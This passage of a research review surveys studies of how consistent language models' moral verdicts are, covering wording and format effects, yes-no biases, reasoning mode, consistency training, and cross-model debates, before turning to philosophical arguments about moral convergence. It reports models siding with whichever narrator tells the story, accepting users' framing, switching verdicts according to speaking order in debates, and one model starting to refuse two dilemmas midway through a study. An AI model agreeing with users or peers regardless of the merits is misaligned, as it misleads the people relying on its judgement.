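The original posts were in the first person. Rewriting them in the third person changed 27.3% of the models' verdicts, but rewriting them in the first person still changed 21.3%. Both rewrites removed the forum's language. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Most of the effect may therefore come from losing the forum's style, and only about six percentage points from changing the narrator. A retelling can also affect how deliberate an act seems, which may be morally relevant.

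Across all 11 kinds of edit, 12.4% of verdicts changed. Of those changes, 58% switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them, so about 7% of all verdicts were fully reversed.

The added remarks sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all posts, remarks of this kind made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. This may not be a mistake, since a narrator who insists on his innocence reveals something about himself.

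The format of the request mattered too. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and moving the instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. When the models received the post without instructions, they blamed the narrator alone in only 9% of cases, compared with 38% in the usual format, and often gave no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than any change to the story. However, they tested format on a sample with equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. Verdicts that blame everyone or nobody changed most easily and were much more common in this sample than among the posts as a whole, so the percentages overstate the effect on a typical post.

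### Yes to both questions, or no to both

Someone who answers "yes" when asked if she approves of an act should answer "no" when asked if she opposes it. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models often broke this rule, answering "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. Huang investigated why.

A model that answers "no" to both questions could be drawn to the word "no", to whichever option comes last, or to rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by varying the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no. The models received equal numbers of questions about approving and opposing, so a consistent model would give affirmative answers exactly half the time. Huang's estimates imply these percentages for three models with reasoning off:

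| Model | "Yes" answers when "yes" came first | "Yes" answers when "no" came first | Affirmative answers with labels A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 51% | 71% |

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are approximate, because about a fifth of its answers to the yes-no questions weren't a clear yes or no. Its answers were mostly "no" whether the question was about approving or opposing, and this pattern nearly disappeared when the labels were letters. Sonnet 4.5 repeated its answers 98.8% of the time, but a machine that always printed "no" would score 100%, so high repeatability is not evidence that the answers express a verdict.

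Luna looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-no questions, but with neutral labels it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time, and about as often with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus. A researcher who only swapped "approve" for "oppose" and reversed the options would have missed this bias.

Luna's preference also depended on the wording. In a further test, Huang asked about the opposite course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". The share of affirmative answers with neutral labels dropped to about 55%, which was not clearly different from half. Luna also avoided the word "yes" in this test, which it had not done before. Neither tendency is therefore a fixed trait of the model.

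These biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to neutral, and mostly vanished where it clearly favoured one side. They are also compatible with stable leanings. When Huang let 21 of the 23 model set-ups state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear choice. In the median set-up, these choices correlated at 0.87 with the ratings on the numerical scales.

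### Answers with and without extended reasoning

Many models can generate a long text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. This is the closest thing they have to reflection, and it might make their verdicts more stable.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared models' moral judgments with thinking mode on and off. In April 2026, five models each judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur took the majority verdict of the three runs. Turning thinking mode on changed that verdict in 1% of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B.

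Some of these changes could be noise, because verdicts varied across the three identical runs in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, even though Madur set the temperature to 0 wherever possible. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, and reasoning changed that label more often than it changed the verdict, in 9 to 19% of scenarios. But the label also varied across identical runs in 4 to 22% of scenarios, so these changes are weak evidence that reasoning alters a model's moral outlook.

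The study also tested ten pairs of scenarios with the same content in different words. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs in both modes. Madur takes this as evidence that small changes of wording do not produce many reversals. Ten pairs are too few to establish that, because even a perfect score is compatible with mismatches on about a quarter of all such pairs.

Reasoning may help models ignore irrelevant personal details, but the evidence is slight. In ten further scenarios, Madur changed only the person's race, religion, nationality or a similar characteristic. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without reasoning and on one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and the other two models stayed at one.

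A model may reason very little even with reasoning turned on. Qwen3.5 produced an average of 2,639 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced only 33, which is a sentence or two. Huang found that at the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 skipped reasoning in 96.5% of its answers. So the 1% figure for Claude may only reflect how little it reasoned.

When models did reason at length, Huang found that some biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its tendency to say "no" to everything, and Luna's share of affirmative answers with neutral labels fell from 71% to 61% at high effort. But when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the format of requests to four older reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), 19.4% of the verdicts still changed. Similarly, telling philosophers to reflect didn't protect them from order effects.

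### Training a model to be consistent

If good reasoning leads to good verdicts, rewarding a model for good arguments should improve its moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this idea on Gemma-4 4B, a small model from 2026.

A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, found 185 conflicts of duty in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logical statements. A program then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas. The small model had to argue each dilemma from five ethical positions, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

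For every dilemma and position, the model wrote eight answers. It then compared each answer with each of the others and chose the better argument. It made every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the winners, without using any information about which verdict was right.

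The judge was reasonably good at recognising arguments that people like. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it reached a firm preference in about two-thirds, and in 78.5% of those pairs it chose the argument people preferred.

After two passes through the dilemmas, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model on three existing sets of moral questions:

| Test | Before training | After training |
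|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that reversed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with the narrator whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Advice that was indirect or evasive | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables matched with the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training halved the reversals and made Gemma much more direct, but no more independent of the person asking. It still sided with whoever was speaking in almost half of the conflicts. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who created that test, had found that other models also affirmed both sides in nearly half of such cases.

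A model can have one kind of consistency without the other. A model that always agreed with the narrator would score perfectly on the first test in the table, because swapping the options would never change its answer, but it would fail the second test completely.

Between the first and second pass, the model's answers used "must" and "should" 24 to 49% more often, depending on the ethical position, and "because" less often. The judge rewarded this decisive style, and the model seems to have learned it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses whatever the user has said as its premise because that is the easiest one available, but they did not test this explanation directly.

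Although training made the model more consistent elsewhere, it became less consistent when comparing people's arguments. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt also reduced its reversals to 2.1% of verdicts. The model sided with both narrators less often, in 26.8% of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29% of its replies, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without the examples.

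Two further training runs gave similar results. One used artificial dilemmas instead of literary ones, and the other trained the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its answers. Both reduced reversals about as much as the main run did, and both left the model slightly more inclined to side with the narrator.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistency can improve without better moral judgement. Their results support this, although the evidence about correctness is weaker than the title suggests. Siding with both narrators is inconsistent unless neither was at fault, so that test mainly shows that one kind of consistency improved while another did not. Only the fables had a fixed right answer, and the drop there was 3.1 points. In the framing test, both scorers found an increase, but its size is uncertain because the small model scored its own replies and the larger model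 flagged more than half of the same replies before training.

The experiment also used one small model and ran each version of the training once, so another run might give somewhat different figures. It shows that fewer reversals don't guarantee better judgement, but not how often consistency and judgement improve together in larger models.

### Later turns and later versions

All four studies collected their verdicts in separate, short exchanges, so they don't show whether a model would keep its verdict if a user kept objecting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2024 experiment on other kinds of questions, by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which models performed worse after a user challenged their answers. A change in a moral verdict would be harder to interpret, because it is reasonable to give in to a good objection. A useful test would compare good objections with empty ones, as the experiment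 on strong and weak arguments did with people.

Huang's published ratings include three successive models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5, on the same 18 dilemmas, although Huang did not set out to study change between versions. With reasoning off, all three leaned the same way on 11 dilemmas. On assisted suicide, for example, they scored 0.52, 0.30 and 0.39 in favour of helping. On six of the other seven, at least one version was within 0.1 of neutral.

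The changes between versions did not clearly accumulate. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 leaned in opposite directions on five dilemmas, as did Sonnet 4.6 and 5, but Sonnet 4.5 and 5 did so on only four. If each update had moved the model's views further from where they started, the oldest and newest versions should have differed most. Three versions from one company are too few to establish a pattern, and Huang warns that the scale may not mean quite the same thing for different models.

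A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Huang reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet partway through the study. A model's answers may depend on the program used to query it, too. In an earlier set of answers, collected through a program that added its own text to each prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings differed by an average of 0.34 from those it gave when Huang queried it directly.

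The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which Huang tested in July and August 2026. The results on changes of perspective come from models at least a year older.

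## Agreement between language models, alone and in debate

A model can reliably repeat its own verdicts and still disagree with other companies' models. How much models seem to disagree depends on whether researchers compare their general priorities or their verdicts on particular cases.

### Similar priorities, different verdicts

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found very similar priorities in models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. Each of their 1,079 dilemmas had six possible actions, each reflecting a different moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. Every model chose the care and fairness actions most often, and rarely chose the sanctity or loyalty ones.

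The dilemmas may have made the models look more alike than they are. GPT-4o wrote both the dilemmas and the actions. The researchers told it to make all six actions equally compelling, but they acknowledge that this was hard. They counted 1,068 dilemmas that represented care and only 803 that represented sanctity. If the caring action was often just the most sensible one, models with different priorities would still have chosen it. People might have chosen it too, but the study had no human respondents. The similarity was also weaker when the models had to accept or reject a single action. GPT-4o, for example, seldom picked the sanctity action out of six, but agreed with it fairly often when asked about it alone.

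Models can also have the same priorities overall and give different verdicts. If two models each choose the caring action in 40% of dilemmas, they may choose it in the same dilemmas or in completely different ones.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash case by case on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". They used the same five possible verdicts as in their work on single models. The table shows how often each pair of models agreed before seeing each other's answers. The chance figures and kappas are calculated from how often each model gave each verdict.

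| Pair | Same verdict | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 47% | 0.36 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 36% | 0.27 |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 45% | 0.15 |

GPT and Gemini agreed on more than half of the dilemmas, but this was only about eight percentage points more than expected by chance. GPT blamed the narrator alone in about 4% of cases, while Gemini did so in about a third.

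Some of the disagreement came from Gemini's sensitivity to its instructions. When the researchers gave it the same posts without mentioning a debate, it repeated its earlier verdict only about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% for GPT. Gemini therefore matched its own verdicts about as often as it matched GPT's, although chance explains less of its agreement with itself (kappa of about 0.34).

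These figures probably understate how often the models would agree on ordinary cases, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept only the 1,000 posts, out of 3,272, on which human commenters disagreed most.

### Larger models and the human average

Two studies seem to conflict on whether models become more alike as they improve. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models were closer to average human preferences and varied less. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that more capable models differ more from each other and from people.

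Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The questions came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the characters' ages, their number and whether they were crossing legally.

For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's choices. If a model spared a group 70% of the time when its members were young and 40% when they were old, the effect of youth would be 0.30. A model's distance from people, D, combines the gaps between its nine effects and the human averages:

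D = √[(gap 1)² + (gap 2)² + … + (gap 9)²]

This distance fell as model size, S, increased:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large should therefore be about 21% closer to the human average, because 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50), so models of similar size could still differ a lot. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

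Some small models may look far from people because their answers are noisy. If a model answered at random, every factor would have zero effect on its answers, which would put it some distance from people with clear preferences. The fall in distance as models grow therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their values become more human.

Models can get closer to people without getting closer to each other. Two models that are each 0.5 from the human average could be identical, or they could be 1.0 apart if they differ from people in opposite ways. At a distance of 0.25, they can be at most 0.5 apart. So a smaller distance from people limits how much two models can disagree, but two small models that share the same errors could still be more alike than two large ones. Takemoto reports reduced variance, judged by eye from a graph, but this also concerns how far models are from people, not from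 each other.

Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The descriptions included a student copying a classmate's exam answers and an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year. Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, models were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, with the largest gap on loyalty.

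The evidence that these gaps grow with capability also comes from looking at a graph of the models' ratings, compressed into two dimensions. On the graph, newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear further from the human average than smaller and earlier ones. Kirgis did not fit a trend to size, and capability is hard to separate from release date and training methods in such a small sample.

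The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. In Takemoto's study, models had to choose who would die, while in Kirgis's they rated how wrong mostly minor offences were. None of the nine Moral Machine factors concerns loyalty, where Kirgis found the largest gap. A model could spare the young as often as people do and still rate the disloyal employee's behaviour as barely wrong. The human averages also come from different groups, with Takemoto's drawn from volunteers around the world and Kirgis's from Americans.

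Kirgis's results are even compatible with models becoming more alike. As they improved, most companies' models moved towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. If they are all moving away from the human average in the same direction, they could be getting closer to each other. To find out, researchers would have to give both sets of questions to the same models, measure the distance between every pair, and check whether it shrinks as the models get larger.

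### The language of the question

One model may also disagree with itself when the same question is in another language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of their questions were translations, and others came from a collection in which people had given their own moral verdicts in each of the six languages. On that collection, the models matched people's verdicts best in English:

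| Language | Match with human verdicts (F1 score, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These scores don't show how often a verdict changed with the language, because the human verdicts differed too. The translated questions are better evidence, since each kept the same official answer in every language. The models usually scored highest in English on these as well, so they must have answered some questions differently in other languages. Farid and colleagues checked the translations and found they largely preserved the original meaning.

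The Hindi score may reflect poor understanding or a habit of answering one way, since a model that gave the same verdict every time would score 0.33 if half of the acts were permissible. The score does not show that models adopt Indian values in Hindi, because if they did, they should match Hindi speakers' verdicts better.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify the ethical reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best overall scores. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was most common. Two answers can therefore appeal to the same ethical theory but reach opposite verdicts.

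### Who changes their verdict in a debate

After recording the first verdicts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models debate in pairs. If two models disagreed, each saw the other's verdict and explanation, and both answered again at the same time. This continued until they agreed or had completed four rounds. Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their answers just to reach consensus.

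By the end of the debates, Claude and GPT agreed on 90.6% of the dilemmas, Claude and Gemini on 88.5%, and GPT and Gemini on 82.6%. Some models contributed much more to this increase than others. The last column below leaves out debates that ended immediately because the models already agreed.

| Debate | Model | Changed its first verdict, all dilemmas | Changed its first verdict, initial disagreements only |
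|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| | GPT | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude | 34.1% | 73% |
| | Gemini | 33.3% | 71% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT | 0.6% | 1% |
| | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, but its apparent firmness depended on when it spoke. In another version of the debate, the models answered in turn, so the second saw the first's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time when GPT spoke second, but only 40% of the time when GPT spoke first.

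GPT therefore tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but readily adopted another model's verdict if it saw that one first. In a statistical model of all the debates, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by about nine. The multiplier was about five for Gemini, and there was almost no effect for Claude. Claude may even have reacted against GPT, since 40% agreement is well below the 66.1% the two reached without seeing each other's answers.

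When all three models debated in sequence, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. With GPT first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the narrator cleared and the other party blamed, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. If good arguments had produced the consensus, the order should have mattered much less.

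The instructions mattered as well. The table shows how often pairs of models failed to agree when they answered simultaneously:

| Pair | Seek the correct verdict | Give consensus equal weight | Try to convince the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that giving consensus equal weight did not raise the consensus rate, but by these figures it raised the rate for two of the three pairs.

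The models' reasons also became more alike when they reached agreement. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that stayed unresolved. One model's reasons may have persuaded the other, or a model that switched for some other reason may have justified its new verdict by borrowing from the explanation it had just read.

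The smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach consensus with the three main models in 28 to 31% of debates, about twice as often as the 70-billion-parameter version, although it changed its verdict more often than any other model. Frequent changes of verdict therefore do not show that a debate is converging. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. They used models without extended reasoning, so newer models may behave differently.

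### From 6% to 95% consensus

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, raised the consensus rate much further by changing the procedure. They ran debates on five scenarios written to create conflict, using GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o. In each debate, three agents spoke for people with different stakes: the person who had to decide, the person most affected and a third party. Cooper and Velásquez compared four designs:

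| Procedure | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents can also propose new actions | 9% |
| A moderator writes a compromise, which agents accept, accept with changes or reject | 0% |
| The moderator adds the requested changes, and agents vote yes or no | 95% |

In the third design, no agent rejected the compromise outright, but the agents did not reach full consensus because each wanted a different change. The fourth design removed the option of accepting with changes, so an agent with reservations had to vote for or against the whole proposal. Of the 246 votes, 242 were in favour.

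The definition of consensus therefore changed with the procedure. It meant that all three agents independently preferred the same action when the rate was 6%, and that none of them vetoed a compromise written to satisfy everyone when the rate was 95%. Three people might all accept an internal inquiry into a fraud and still disagree about whether a colleague should report it.

The 95% also counts only the 82 of Cooper and Velásquez's 100 debates that produced a compromise and reached the final vote. Of those votes, 78 were unanimous, so the rate is 78% if the other 18 debates count as failures. On 30 everyday dilemmas, each debated once with each of two models, the agents agreed before the vote in 22 of 60 debates and voted unanimously in another 35. Cooper and Velásquez call this 100% convergence, although three of the votes were not unanimous.

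The procedure may still be useful. Groups of people in Buenos Aires also reached agreement through members with moderate views. A hospital committee may need a decision everyone can accept more than it needs a shared moral theory. The four rejections were also informative, because they came from roles whose interests the compromise harmed.

### Debates between copies of one model

Copies of the same model share their training and parameters, so any change during their discussion must come from the discussion or from randomness. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had groups of two or three copies of a model discuss sacrificial dilemmas and similar cases for six rounds. Each copy rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. The study covered six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

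The groups accepted rule-breaking more than single copies did. Across all the dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 36% higher in groups, similar to the 45% in one of the experiments with human groups. The shift was larger in personal dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, where the odds were about 81% higher. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal ones, such as throwing a switch. GPT-4.1 shifted clearly only in groups of three.

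The reasons for the shift seemed to differ between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences, whereas Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with worse consequences. Six rounds of discussion produce much more text than a single answer, so arguing at length might have shifted the ratings even without a partner.

As with the human groups, averaging as in the DeGroot model can't easily explain this shift. Pokharel and Dantu found a more striking departure from averaging when three copies of the same language model discussed medical diagnoses. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, no copy initially gave the correct disease a probability above about 0.60, but after discussion the probability reached 0.93. With Llama, the probability rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27%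 for gpt-oss-20b.

To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden anchor to the DeGroot model. The anchor is a view that keeps pulling an agent towards it whatever its neighbour says:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

Suppose an agent gives a disease a probability of 0.5, its neighbour gives 0.6, and the agent's anchor is 0.9. If α and β are both 0.3, the new opinion is 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.65, which is higher than either agent's starting opinion. If all the copies have similar anchors, they can agree on a view that none of them initially expressed.

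The evidence for anchors is limited. When Pokharel and Dantu fitted the anchor model to some runs and used it to predict others, it clearly beat the simpler models only for Llama. They also inferred the anchor from the answers rather than observing it inside the language models. The movement did not make Llama especially accurate either, as its groups favoured the correct disease in only 43% of runs. Nobody has tested whether anchors explain the utilitarian shift in moral discussions.

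### Shared data, similar tuning or the procedure

Jotautaitė and colleagues believe that models have similar priorities because companies in Western industrialised countries developed them and their training data reflected those countries' values. They did not test this, and some evidence doesn't fit. In Kirgis's graph, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were near those from Meta and xAI, and closer to the American average than many models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 cleared the narrator in 91% of cases, and its rate was closer to GPT's than Claude's or Gemini's was. But a Chinese company can also train its models on a lot of English text, so these results don't rule out shared training data as the explanation.

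Even if models agree because they share training data, they probably aren't repeating the same passages from it. Farid and colleagues compared more than 26,000 responses with training texts and found that only about 3% of the wording overlapped. The related training texts also differed considerably between languages, although the ethical reasoning was mostly similar.

Models may also agree because they are tuned in similar ways. Tuning is the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe, and many companies reward similar behaviour. Kirgis suggests, for example, that models may be lenient about disloyalty because companies train them to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty. Models cluster by company, which fits this idea, but each company also chooses its own training data, which could explain the clustering too.

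Comparing models before and after tuning could help separate these causes. If untuned models from different companies already favour the same verdicts, shared data is the more likely explanation. If they agree only after tuning, the tuning is probably responsible. Takemoto mostly avoided untuned models because they often answer questions unreliably, but researchers could instead compare the probabilities these models give to "right" and "wrong" as the next word.

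A more decisive experiment would take two models trained on different texts and tune one copy of each by one method and a second copy by another. If copies of the same model agreed more than copies tuned by the same method, the training texts would matter more than the tuning. If they agreed less, the tuning would matter more. None of these studies ran this experiment.

The effect of the debate procedure is much better established, because researchers varied the procedure while keeping the models the same. Debate raised agreement between Claude and GPT from 66.1% to 90.6%, and reversing their speaking order changed first-round agreement from about 40% to almost 90%. It is still unclear how much of this agreement comes from arguments. Researchers could test this by showing a model a supposed partner's verdict with good reasons, bad reasons or none, and checking whether the reasons affect how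 often the model agrees.

Even if the arguments were responsible, the agreement would not outlast the conversation, because a debate leaves the models' parameters unchanged.

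## Philosophical arguments about agreement under ideal reflection

Philosophers have asked what people would agree on under ideal reflection, with full information and without the influences that affect actual discussions. For example, the speaking order could decide the verdict in debates between language models, and people in groups sometimes give in to the majority.

### A prediction, a definition and a denial

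Philosophers make three claims about ideal reflection. The first is a prediction that people who reflected ideally would agree about right and wrong. The second is a definition, on which an act is right because such people would agree in favouring it. The third is that moral truth does not require this agreement, so an act could be wrong even if ideal reflection left people divided.

Someone can predict that people would agree on moral questions under ideal reflection without defining moral truth as whatever they would agree on. Physicists with perfect instruments would probably agree on the mass of the electron, but their agreement wouldn't give the electron its mass.

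The philosopher Michael Smith defended both the prediction and a version of the definition in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. As *Moral Error Theory* explains, Smith analyses moral reasons in terms of what fully rational people would all want once they had reached reflective equilibrium. If their desires would not converge, there are no moral reasons in Smith's sense, so his account of morality depends on the prediction being true.

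### Smith's argument from history

Smith's evidence for the prediction is historical. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, people once disagreed about slavery as deeply as they now disagree about other questions, and moral argument helped end that dispute. Smith mentions workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as similar cases. If argument has tended to produce agreement so far, it should do so even more among fully rational people. Second, Smith claims that the best explanation of this tendency is that people have been converging on moral truths, which are far from obvious but can be discovered by reasoning.

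Michael Huemer gave a broader version in 2016. He points out that opinion on war, torture, execution, slavery and women's suffrage has moved in the same liberal direction over centuries and across much of the world. If each change had its own local cause, he argues, the overall pattern would be a large coincidence. He thinks the simpler explanation is that people overcame their biases and saw that liberal views were correct.

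The pattern is less uniform than this suggests, since surveys show that countries have moved apart on abortion, divorce and homosexuality since the 1980s. But Hassan accepts the historical trend for the sake of argument and asks what caused it.

People may accept a bad conclusion because the speaker is eloquent or attractive, or because they are afraid to stand out. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room judged how far a spot of light seemed to move. Their estimates differed at first but converged once they had to announce them to a group. Power can also affect agreement. David Sobel notes that people have often aimed moral arguments at those badly placed to object, and Hassan suggests that colonised peoples could lose the institutions and vocabulary that sustained their own views.

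Pressure can also produce agreement without argument. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule paid a tax that they could avoid by converting, and their descendants grew up with the rulers' norms. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a more recent example in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain, which weakens Smith's best example.

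Such cases don't fully answer Huemer, who wants an explanation of the whole trend. Shared interests might explain it. Most people are safer in a society that treats them as equals, so they have reason to support equality whether or not it is morally required. Friedrich Nietzsche also appealed to interests, but he claimed that the weak adopted values such as equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong and take revenge on them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that norms survive better when they fit people's emotional responses. Such interests or emotions could influence many societies at once, so the common direction would not be a coincidence.

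Hassan goes too far in claiming that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats Smith's argument. Smith is inferring the best explanation, so a rival has to be better than his, not just possible. Several causes can also work together. British pressure helps explain why other countries gave up slavery, but it doesn't explain why Britain turned against it, and the abolitionists' arguments may have mattered a great deal in Britain. Hassan is right, however, that Smith needs detailed history to show that good arguments were the main cause of convergence. The experiment in which a strong defence of incest persuaded more people than a weak one shows only that good arguments can change minds under favourable conditions.

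### The argument from disagreement

Opponents of moral realism start from the disagreements that remain. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known modern version of their argument in 1977, when he argued that moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they have perceived that monogamy is right. He found this more plausible than the idea that most societies have perceived the same objective values very badly. He thought scientists, by contrast, disagree because their evidence is inadequate.

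The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation of moral codes is compatible with the existence of moral facts. To use disagreement as evidence against realism, his followers need a further premise, such as David Wiggins's principle that a truth will command agreement under favourable circumstances. But then only disagreement under favourable circumstances counts, and realists can answer that the people who now disagree are not in such circumstances. They may be wrong about the facts, reason badly or have something to gain from one answer. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people had pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it was too early to give up hope of agreement.

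Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examined several versions of the argument from disagreement against moral realism and concluded that disagreement itself has almost no weight against realism. The crudest version is that there is no moral truth about slavery because the ancient Greeks accepted it and we don't. This doesn't follow, because the Greeks could have been wrong.

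Enoch takes the explanatory version more seriously, but thinks realists can explain most disagreement without giving up moral facts. He emphasises self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries must give nearly all their money to famine relief. Even if they are right, self-interest can explain why almost nobody believes them, because accepting their view would mean either giving up one's way of life or regarding oneself as a terrible person. Mathematicians seldom have so much at stake in a theorem, which helps explain why they disagree less. Enoch also notes that moral views tend to match people's interests, so it would be surprising if the rich favoured socialism and the poor favoured libertarianism.

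Self-interest can't explain all moral disagreement, because people also disagree about trolley problems and about which stranger should get a kidney, where they have nothing to gain from either answer. Realists can say that these cases are hard, or that some have no determinate answer, but Enoch admits that such explanations are only sketches. He also doubts that better information would be enough to end all moral disagreement, since a Nazi who learned more about the physiology of pain would not necessarily come to believe in human rights.

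Enoch, who defends realism, concedes that widespread moral disagreement deprives realists of one possible source of support, since they could have cited wide agreement as evidence that people were discovering something. He regards the loss as small because his own case for realism rests on the claim that nobody can sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others. The loss is greater for a realist who relies on Smith's historical argument.

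### Disagreements that facts and interests don't explain

John Doris, Stephen Stich and their colleagues looked for actual disagreements that would probably survive ideal reflection. Fitzpatrick (2014) discusses two of their examples in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*.

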